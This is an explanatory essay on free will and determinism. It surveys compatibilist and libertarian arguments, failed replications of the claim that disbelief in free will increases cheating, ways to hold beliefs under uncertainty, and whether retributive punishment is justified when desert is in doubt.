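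Derk Pereboom challenges compatibilists with another story, in which neuroscientists secretly give a man selfish desires. The man reasons from them in an ordinary way and commits a murder. Most people hesitate to blame him, and Pereboom asks why we should judge him differently if genes and upbringing had the same effect. A compatibilist can answer that the scientists were using the man, which genes can't do. But that seems to be a reason to blame the scientists as well as the man, and it doesn't explain how he had less control than someone shaped by genes and upbringing.

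*Libertarians* about free will (the name is unrelated to politics here) hold that people are sometimes free, and that this requires indeterminism. Robert Kane answered the objection about luck with the example of a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She is trying to make herself stop and help, and also trying to make herself go on. Even if nothing determines which effort wins, she will have succeeded at something she was trying to do, for reasons of her own. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an undetermined act must be an accident, like a twitch, but Kane's account gives her no further control over which effort wins.

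Potter and colleagues think the problem comes from a mistaken picture of chance, in which isolated random events interrupt an otherwise deterministic brain. They argue that physics leaves the future open everywhere, all the time, so the question is how people prevent nearly all the physically possible futures and get the one they chose. They also say that physics has already refuted determinism, partly because the uncertainty principle rules out exact states. The uncertainty principle doesn't establish this, since Bohm's deterministic theory gives particles exact positions and makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics. Their question about control is a good one, but a compatibilist can ask it too and may be able to accept the same answer.

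If libertarians are right about what responsibility requires, learning that determinism is true would show that nobody is responsible in their sense. Learning only that some events are undetermined would show very little, because libertarians need indeterminism in human decisions, and the random decay of a radium atom on a distant planet would not make the businesswoman responsible. Potter and colleagues quote Pereboom saying that even if quantum events are random, the indeterminacy may all but vanish at the level of nerve cells.

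### What happens when people believe it

The effects of believing in determinism are separate from the effects of its being true. A lecture against free will might make its audience behave worse, or do no harm, whether or not the lecturer is right.

In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published two experiments that seemed to show such harm. *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, by Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, describes both. In the first, 30 students read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick, either one arguing against free will or one about consciousness that didn't mention free will. The students then did 20 arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly. Those who read the passage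 against free will cheated more often, by 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect.

The second experiment had about 120 participants in five groups. Three groups spent a minute on each of 15 statements, which were all for free will in one group, all against it in another and all neutral in the third. They then answered 15 exam questions for $1 per correct answer and could overpay themselves without getting caught. The group that read the statements against free will took the most money, by 0.84 standard deviations. Another group read the same statements but had no chance to cheat, and earned less, which suggests the statements had not simply made people better at the questions.

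Later researchers have mostly failed to repeat these results. Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated the first experiment with 621 people, some of whom read an easier version of the passage. The passage made no detectable difference to belief in free will. The difference in cheating was 0.076 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.082 to 0.22. People who believed less in free will were not more likely to cheat.

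Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran five studies. In two of them, with 283 and 268 people, Crick's passage changed neither belief in free will nor cheating. In the largest, with 982 people, the 15 statements lowered belief in free will slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations. Participants then marked their own answers to a 15-question test in private, so any extra cheating would have raised the average score. Those who had read the statements against free will claimed 9.88 correct answers on average, and the others claimed 10.11.

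*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. On average, arguments against free will lowered belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations and raised belief in determinism by 0.17. Their estimated effect on antisocial behaviour, an increase of 0.33 standard deviations across 23 experiments, fell to zero after correction for the tendency of small experiments to find large effects and large ones almost none. This pattern often appears when small studies with dull results go unpublished.

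Only eight experiments measured cheating. Their average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.91, and correction reduced this estimate to zero as well. Genschow and colleagues warn that such corrections are unreliable with so few experiments. A separate test, based on how the significant results were distributed, gave no clear evidence for or against an effect on behaviour.

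There is no good evidence that reading an argument against free will makes people cheat. The experiments are much weaker evidence about someone who becomes convinced and stays convinced for years, because the readings shifted beliefs only a little, and the shift had shrunk by the end of the session.

The experiments also have little to do with bare determinism. Nadelhoffer and colleagues used a questionnaire that measures "scientific determinism" partly by agreement with the statement "Your genes determine your future". A determinist who thinks upbringing matters more than genes would disagree with it, and someone who believes in quantum chance might agree. In their first study, agreement with such statements rose by 0.54 standard deviations while belief in free will did not fall. This would make sense if many participants were compatibilists, though one result from 162 people can't establish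 that.

### How much of the idleness claim survives

A reasonable decision could change with the answer. Ruth's might, if she reasons evidentially or follows Kment. But her bet is a strange one, and a bet can make almost any question matter. Whether a jar holds an even number of rice grains matters to someone who is offered good odds on it.

Learning only whether determinism is true seems to give people no reason to change what they do about money, health or safety, unless they care about the exact state of yesterday's atoms for its own sake. They would also need to learn something more specific about what someone can predict or control. If physicists found a hidden variable that fixes when radium atoms decay, and learned to measure it, any company that used those decays to generate passwords would have to find another source of randomness. A hidden variable that nobody could ever measure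 would make no difference to the company. It might still matter to physicists deciding whether to keep looking, since even untestable doctrines can guide research.

This claim is harder to apply to blame. A manager who says that determinism is irrelevant to whether an employee deserves to be fired is assuming either that compatibilism is true or that chance would not make the employee any more responsible. Both positions are respectable, but libertarians reject them, and the mathematics of betting gives no reason to think libertarians are wrong.

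## How to believe and act while the question stays open

A judge has to sentence a defendant even if she cannot tell whether he could have acted otherwise. She needs a policy for deciding in the meantime, unlike a physicist, who can put off the question of whether the past fixed the moment of a radium decay. There are several such policies, and each has drawbacks.

### Suspending judgement

Suspending judgement on a claim means neither believing nor disbelieving it. The best argument for doing this with determinism is that people who do so can't be mistaken, and they lose nothing by it when no decision is pressing. Even William James, the best-known defender of belief without proof, recommended it for most scientific questions. In *The Will to Believe*, he asked what difference it makes to most of us whether we have a theory of the Röntgen rays (X-rays, then newly discovered), and he thought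 it better to keep weighing the reasons for and against.

People who suspend judgement can still want to know the answer. James called an investigator with no interest in the result "the positive fool". He thought the most useful investigator was eager for one side to be right and equally nervous about being deceived.

The main drawback of having no opinion is that it gives little help in deciding what to do. A walker who has no view on whether a mushroom is poisonous must still eat it or leave it. Leaving it is sensible because even a small probability of poisoning outweighs the benefit of a free meal, but that reasoning needs a probability. Two people can both suspend judgement on determinism although one thinks it 30 per cent likely and the other 60, and if they ever have to bet on it, they may need to bet differently.

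### Why fifty-fifty is not neutral

Someone who knows nothing either way might give each answer a credence of one half. This follows the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal credence to every alternative when there is no reason to favour one. But the result depends on what counts as an alternative.

| Alternatives, each with equal credence | Credence in determinism |
|---|---|
| Determinism; indeterminism | 1/2 |
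| Determinism; chance, but not in human choices; chance in human choices | 1/3 |
| Textbook collapse; Bohm's theory; Everett's interpretation | 2/3 |
| No undetermined events; up to 1 per cent of events; 1 to 2 per cent; and so on up to 100 | 1/101 |

Each row treats its own alternatives equally. The first row isn't the natural choice just because the question has two answers. "Is the next card the queen of hearts?" also has two answers, but with an ordinary shuffled pack they aren't equally likely. "Indeterminism" covers a huge variety of possible worlds, and counting them all as one alternative means taking a view on how plausible they are.

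Someone can instead judge how plausible each particular theory is. She might give 20 per cent to Everett's theory, 10 to Bohm's, 45 to theories with collapse, and 25 to theories nobody has thought of yet. Everett's and Bohm's theories are deterministic, so if she thinks two in five of the unknown theories would be too, her credence in determinism is 20 + 10 + 10 = 40 per cent. She can defend each number by citing, for example, a theory's simplicity, and when evidence comes in she knows which numbers to change. She can also use her credence in determinism to guide any decision that depends on the answer.

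The drawback is that her numbers are always more exact than her reasons for them. She could not explain why she chose 45 per cent for collapse and not 50. Another careful person might settle on 60 per cent for determinism, and if all the available evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, nothing they observe will bring their estimates closer.

### A range of credences

Someone who thinks no single number is right can hold a range, which philosophers call an *imprecise credence*. A credence of 30 to 70 per cent in determinism means her reasons rule out anything lower or higher but do not favour any number in between. When evidence arrives, she applies Bayes' rule to every number in the range. A result four times as likely if determinism is true as if it is false would move her range to between 63 and 90 per cent.

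The best argument for using a range of probabilities is that it distinguishes ignorance from knowledge of the odds. A person who has watched a fair coin land thousands of times and a person who has never thought about determinism might both say "50 per cent", but only the first has good grounds for that exact number.

A range of credences can be too wide, though. Suppose someone expresses total ignorance with a range that includes every number between 0 and 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million raises a credence of one in a trillion only to about one in a million, and her range contains even smaller numbers. However much evidence she gets, the range stays just as wide, so she can never learn from it.

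Adam Elga raised a different problem in 2010, about action. Suppose the woman with the range of 30 to 70 per cent knows she will get two offers, one right after the other. The first bet loses $10 if determinism is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if determinism is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But across her range, the expected value of each bet runs from −$2.50 to $7.50. If she takes only bets that have a positive expected value at every point in the range, she refuses both and gives up the $5.

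She could resolve beforehand to take both bets. But when the second arrives, her range gives her no more reason to take it than if she had made no plan, so she has to rely on the resolution. Elga concluded that rational people have exact credences. A more modest conclusion is that anyone with a range also needs a rule for acting on it, and that the obvious cautious rule can waste money.

Nolland recommends believing only what the rival theories share, which means accepting part of a theory and suspending judgement on the rest. A physicist can accept the measured probabilities of radium decay without a view on whether anything determines each decay. Nolland also allows scientists to use a deterministic model to decide what to measure next, since they can do this without believing that the model holds at every scale. Believing only the shared claims keeps what the evidence supports best, but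 it doesn't help when a decision depends on a point where the theories differ.

### Clifford's rule and James's exception

The remaining policy is to believe one answer because believing it does some good. The English mathematician W. K. Clifford gave the classic argument against this in *The Ethics of Belief*, which holds that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". In his example, a shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in a ship he knows is old and has often needed repairs. An overhaul would be expensive, so he talks himself into believing the ship is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and would hold him just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because the wrong lay in how he formed his belief.

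Clifford faults the shipowner for his belief as well as for letting the ship sail without an inspection. He argues that someone who has already made up his mind cannot inspect fairly, and that careless believing becomes a habit that spreads to other people.

Clifford's rule still leaves room for action. He says we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not justify belief, because acting can produce the evidence we lack. The more common complaint is that nobody could follow the rule consistently. Van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, notes that some philosophers expect it to lead to impossible demands, such as a demand for evidence that our senses are reliable. This is a problem for applying the rule "always" and "everywhere", but one could still keep it for beliefs that put other people in danger.

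James called a choice between beliefs an option, and he rejected the rule for a limited class of options. An option is *live* if both answers strike the person as real possibilities. It is *forced* if it cannot be avoided. "Go out with your umbrella or without it" is not forced, because one can stay at home. An option is *momentous* if the stakes are high and the opportunity will not come again, like an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. When an option meets all three conditions and by its nature cannot be settled by evidence, James thought people may decide based on their hopes and feelings. He argued that refusing to decide is also a decision based on feeling, with the same risk of missing the truth.

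James thought that believing truths and avoiding errors were separate aims, and that Clifford put avoiding errors first. Someone who cared only about avoiding errors would believe nothing. James compared this to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

James's exception doesn't help the shipowner, since an inspection would have settled his question. The exception works best for beliefs that become true partly because people hold them. A few bandits can rob a whole train because each passenger expects that if he resists, he will be shot before anyone else joins in. If the passengers all believed the others would resist too, they would all resist, and the belief would be correct. But believing in chance cannot make a radium atom's decay any less determined.

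James nevertheless applied the same approach to free will. In his lecture on determinism, he held that because the facts cannot decide the question, people take sides according to which kind of world seems more rational to them. He chose to assume that we are free and to act accordingly. He thought that if we are free, affirming our freedom is a fitting first free act. Kyle Bromhall connects this choice with James's poor physical and mental health as a younger man, and with his reading of the French philosopher Charles Renouvier, which encouraged him to make believing in free will his first free act.

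For most people, determinism seems to fail at least two of James's conditions. Evidence can bear on it, as the Bell tests did for anyone whose credences were unevenly spread over local theories. People are also rarely forced to take a position on it. James lists "the causality of conscious states" among the questions on which most of us need no opinion, and that is close to the question of whether the past fixes our choices. Someone who cannot get out of bed because he thinks everything is already settled may be an exception.

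James's policy has another problem even where it applies. It can entitle one person to believe in chance because it gives her hope, and another to believe in determinism because it consoles him, although one of them must be wrong. James accepted this, since he defended a right to believe "at our own risk", but a belief is harder to defend on those grounds when other people bear the risk.

### What an answer would be worth

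Before paying to investigate a question, people can calculate how much the answer would improve their decisions. Suppose someone must choose between two policies with these payoffs:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | −6 |
| Policy B | 0 | 0 |

If her credence in determinism is one half, A has an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2. B is worth 0, so without more information she chooses A.

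Now suppose an infallible source offers to tell her first whether determinism is true. If it is true, she will choose A and get 10, and if it is false, she will choose B and get 0. Before she hears the answer, her expected payoff is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, compared with 2 without the offer. Perfect information is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to her, so she should not give up more than that for it.

A test that is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true, is worth less. If the result is determinism, her credence in determinism rises to 80 per cent and A is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8. If the result is indeterminism, her credence in determinism falls to 20 per cent, A is worth −2.8, and she switches to B. The two results are equally likely, so her expected payoff is 3.4 and the test is worth 1.4.

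A test that is right 60 per cent of the time is real evidence, but it is worth nothing to her. If it reports indeterminism, her credence in determinism falls to 40 per cent, but A is still worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 0.4, so she chooses A whatever the test reports. A single test has to be right more than 62.5 per cent of the time to change her choice.

A test with a likelihood ratio of 1 is also worth nothing, and repeating it or combining it with others of the same kind won't help. She may have good reason to want the answer, which is worth 3, but that doesn't give her a reason to pay for even a million such tests.

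Her choice also depends on her credence. If she had counted three alternatives and given determinism one third, A would have been worth −0.67 and she would have chosen B. If her credence is a range from 30 to 70 per cent, A is worth anything from −1.2 to 5.2, and she might prefer a third policy that is worth 1 either way. Such a policy is a *hedge*, which gives up some possible gain for an acceptable result whichever answer is true.

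Finally, suppose that A paid 10 if determinism were true and 1 if it were false, while B still paid 0. A would be better than B on either answer, so she would choose it whatever she learned, and even perfect information would be worth nothing. (It might still satisfy her curiosity, which the payoffs leave out.)

### Punishing people who may not deserve it

Locking up a man who keeps attacking strangers protects other people whether or not he acts freely. If that is reason enough to detain him, the state doesn't need to know whether he has free will. *Retributivists*, however, hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did. If nobody has the kind of free will this requires, making people suffer for that reason does them undeserved harm.

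In 2001 Derk Pereboom proposed holding claims about free will to the standard that criminal courts use for guilt, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Vilhauer's *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible* (2015) develops the idea with a story about a man called Skip. Neuroscientists implant a device in Skip's brain against his will. The device may, at random, take over his reasoning and make him do something terrible. Nobody, including Skip, can tell whether it has operated. After he commits a murder, other scientists find the device and remove it. Vilhauer thinks it would be wrong to make Skip suffer for the murder even if there were a 99 per cent chance that the device had not operated.

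Praise can require less proof, because the standard of proof depends on the harm a mistake would do. Pip, who has a similar device that may make him act heroically, rescues someone from a shark. Vilhauer thinks we may praise Pip even if there is only a 1 per cent probability that the courage was his own, provided that the praise harms nobody.

Vilhauer then argues that there is room for reasonable doubt about free will in general. Anyone who thinks the debate brings people closer to the truth, or helps them understand it better, must accept that the debate includes reasonable objections, and reasonable objections are grounds for reasonable doubt. This seems too quick, because Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves helped people understand infinite sums but do not make it reasonable to doubt that arrows fly. A better reason for doubting free will is that the arguments on each side remain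 strong enough that people who know them well still disagree.

Kolber (2018), in *Punishment and Moral Risk*, points out that a retributivist has to be confident about more than free will. He lists nine claims, including that suffering is an appropriate response to wrongdoing, that the state may impose it, and that the particular sentence is proportionate. If someone is 95 per cent confident of each claim and the claims are independent, her confidence in all nine is 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent. If they are not independent, the figure could be as low as 55 per cent or, if the claims tend to be true together, as high as 95 per cent.

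How confident should she be before making someone suffer? Suppose she considers undeserved suffering ten times as bad as failing to impose deserved suffering. If p is her credence that the man deserves it, imposing it is better than sparing him only if

p > 10(1 − p)

which means p must be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. At 63 per cent she should spare him.

Atiq (2018), in *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?*, rejects Kolber's standard. Jurors have to be sure that the defendant pulled the trigger, but nobody asks them to be sure that people have free will. A guilty verdict therefore requires high confidence only that the defendant deserves punishment if anyone can. Atiq also thinks the retributivist's absolute prohibition covers knowingly or intentionally harming someone who doesn't deserve it, but not merely risking such harm. A judge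 who is 50 per cent confident that a man deserves punishment doesn't know that he is undeserving, so she wouldn't knowingly harm an undeserving person by punishing him.

Atiq considers the obvious reply that if five people each have an independent 50 per cent probability of deserving their punishment, the probability that at least one does not is about 97 per cent. He answers that the judge still doesn't know which one. He compares this with a vaccine that prevents a debilitating disease. We may think it right to distribute the vaccine even though it will almost certainly kill some unidentified person in a large population.

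But as Atiq notes, these probabilities may not be independent. If the doubt is about whether anyone has free will, either all five have it or none does. The state would be taking a 50 per cent risk of wronging every person it punishes on grounds of desert. People who take a vaccine also expect to benefit from it, whereas a prisoner usually gains little from his own suffering. So the risk still seems a strong reason against harsh punishment, even if retributivism does not absolutely forbid taking it. Atiq himself considers present punishments extremely harsh and unjustifiable.

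*Humility, Not Doubt*, another reply to Kolber, argues that putting percentages on moral claims is a mistake. Because experiments cannot test whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer, it recommends holding the view that survives the best arguments and staying ready to change it. This may be good advice about forming moral views, but it doesn't show how to act on a view that could be wrong. Someone who is almost sure that a practice is harmless, and would be horrified to learn otherwise, has a reason to be careful even if she cannot give a percentage.

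Other retributivists think the burden of proof lies with the doubters. The legal scholar Stephen Morse, whom Caruso (2018) discusses in *Justice without Retribution*, would keep the common-sense view of responsibility until someone refutes it decisively. Caruso replies that this standard may be fair for belief in the external world, but nobody uses that belief to justify making people suffer. He thinks that when a mistake would cause serious harm, the burden falls on whoever wants to do the harm. Another legal scholar, Larry Alexander, considers the problem of free will insoluble and thinks we cannot do without holding people responsible. Caruso answers that several countries have already moved away from retributive punishment.

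Some philosophical doubts should not change how we treat people. We can doubt whether other people have minds, but it would be monstrous to act on that doubt. In *Taking Free Will Skepticism Seriously* (2012), Vilhauer argues that doubting free will is different, partly because it is compatible with our basic moral reasons. Someone who doubts that a prisoner has free will can still care about his pain, but would lose the reason to care by doubting that he has a mind.

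Caruso would replace retributive punishment with detention modelled on quarantine, which people carrying a dangerous disease may have to accept even though they are blameless. The state would detain only people who pose a serious threat, under the least restrictive conditions that remove the threat. Shaw (2024) replies in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation* that such detention could last for decades, so the argument for it must meet the same high standard as the argument for retributive punishment. It would be odd to demand proof beyond reasonable doubt to justify a small retributive fine but accept less to justify a lifetime in a secure hospital.

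Shaw expects the case for quarantine can meet this standard. We need not be certain that the detained person would have hurt anyone. If pressing a button carried a 10 per cent risk of destroying the world, we could be sure it was right to stop people from pressing it. But the philosopher John Lemos objects that quarantine gives no clear reason not to detain people who have committed no crime but probably will. Detention is therefore the better policy under both answers only if there are strict limits on whom the state may detain.

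McCormick (2018), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Libertarian Free Will*, reviews Lemos's argument that we should believe in libertarian free will on moral grounds, though empirical evidence for it is lacking. Lemos thinks we need this belief to apply Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. McCormick objects that Lemos has not shown that giving up the belief would be worse than harming people who may not deserve it. Anyone who takes James's risk of believing without enough evidence in this case puts other people in danger, much as the shipowner did.

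Learning whether determinism is true would help less than one might expect in deciding whether people deserve punishment. Compatibilists think people can deserve it whether or not determinism is true, and most of the sceptics Caruso describes think nobody can deserve it either way. Libertarians have the most reason to change their minds, but Caruso quotes van Inwagen as saying that he would become a compatibilist if science gave compelling reasons to believe in determinism. Van Inwagen would therefore continue to hold people responsible either way, so even a perfect test of determinism would not guide him on punishment. Physics experiments will not resolve the most important doubt, which is about what desert requires.

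### A procedure

Someone facing a question that may have no test can take four steps in order.

1. State which version of the question is at issue, and in particular whether it concerns a bare thesis or a specific theory.
2. Work out what else each answer implies when combined with things we already know, and look for a difference that someone could observe.
3. Check whether any decision would change with the answer, and what the available tests would be worth.
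4. If the question is still open, suspend judgement when nothing depends on it. When something does, use a credence if there are reasons to support one, and hedge if there are not or if a mistake would seriously harm someone.

Determinism by itself implies almost nothing that anyone could check, but a specific theory of random collapse implies that xenon should glow faintly, and detectors can look for that. A householder buying insurance can suspend judgement on both, because her decision depends on neither. A physicist deciding which detector to build needs to judge how probable the specific theories are, but not how probable determinism is. A legislator who is unsure whether criminals deserve to suffer can hedge by choosing sentences that protect the public and that she could defend even if nobody deserves to suffer.

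In 1900 the existence of atoms also looked like a question that might have no test. The physicist Ernst Mach and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald considered atoms a convenient fiction at best, because nobody could observe one. The claim that matter consists of tiny parts predicted very little by itself, but a more specific theory held that molecules are always moving, with an average energy that depends on the temperature. In 1905 Albert Einstein calculated how this motion should affect something large enough to see. In still water, molecules should knock around a grain a thousandth of a millimetre wide, so that it typically drifts about six thousandths of a millimetre in one minute and twice as far in four minutes.

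A chemist who used the formula H₂O to calculate weights did the same sums whether or not atoms were real, so she could reasonably suspend judgement. But a physicist choosing what to measure had a good reason to look through a microscope. Jean Perrin did so in Paris from 1908, and found that tiny grains suspended in liquid moved as Einstein had predicted they would if atoms were real. Ostwald, who had argued for years that chemistry could do without atoms, accepted them in 1909.
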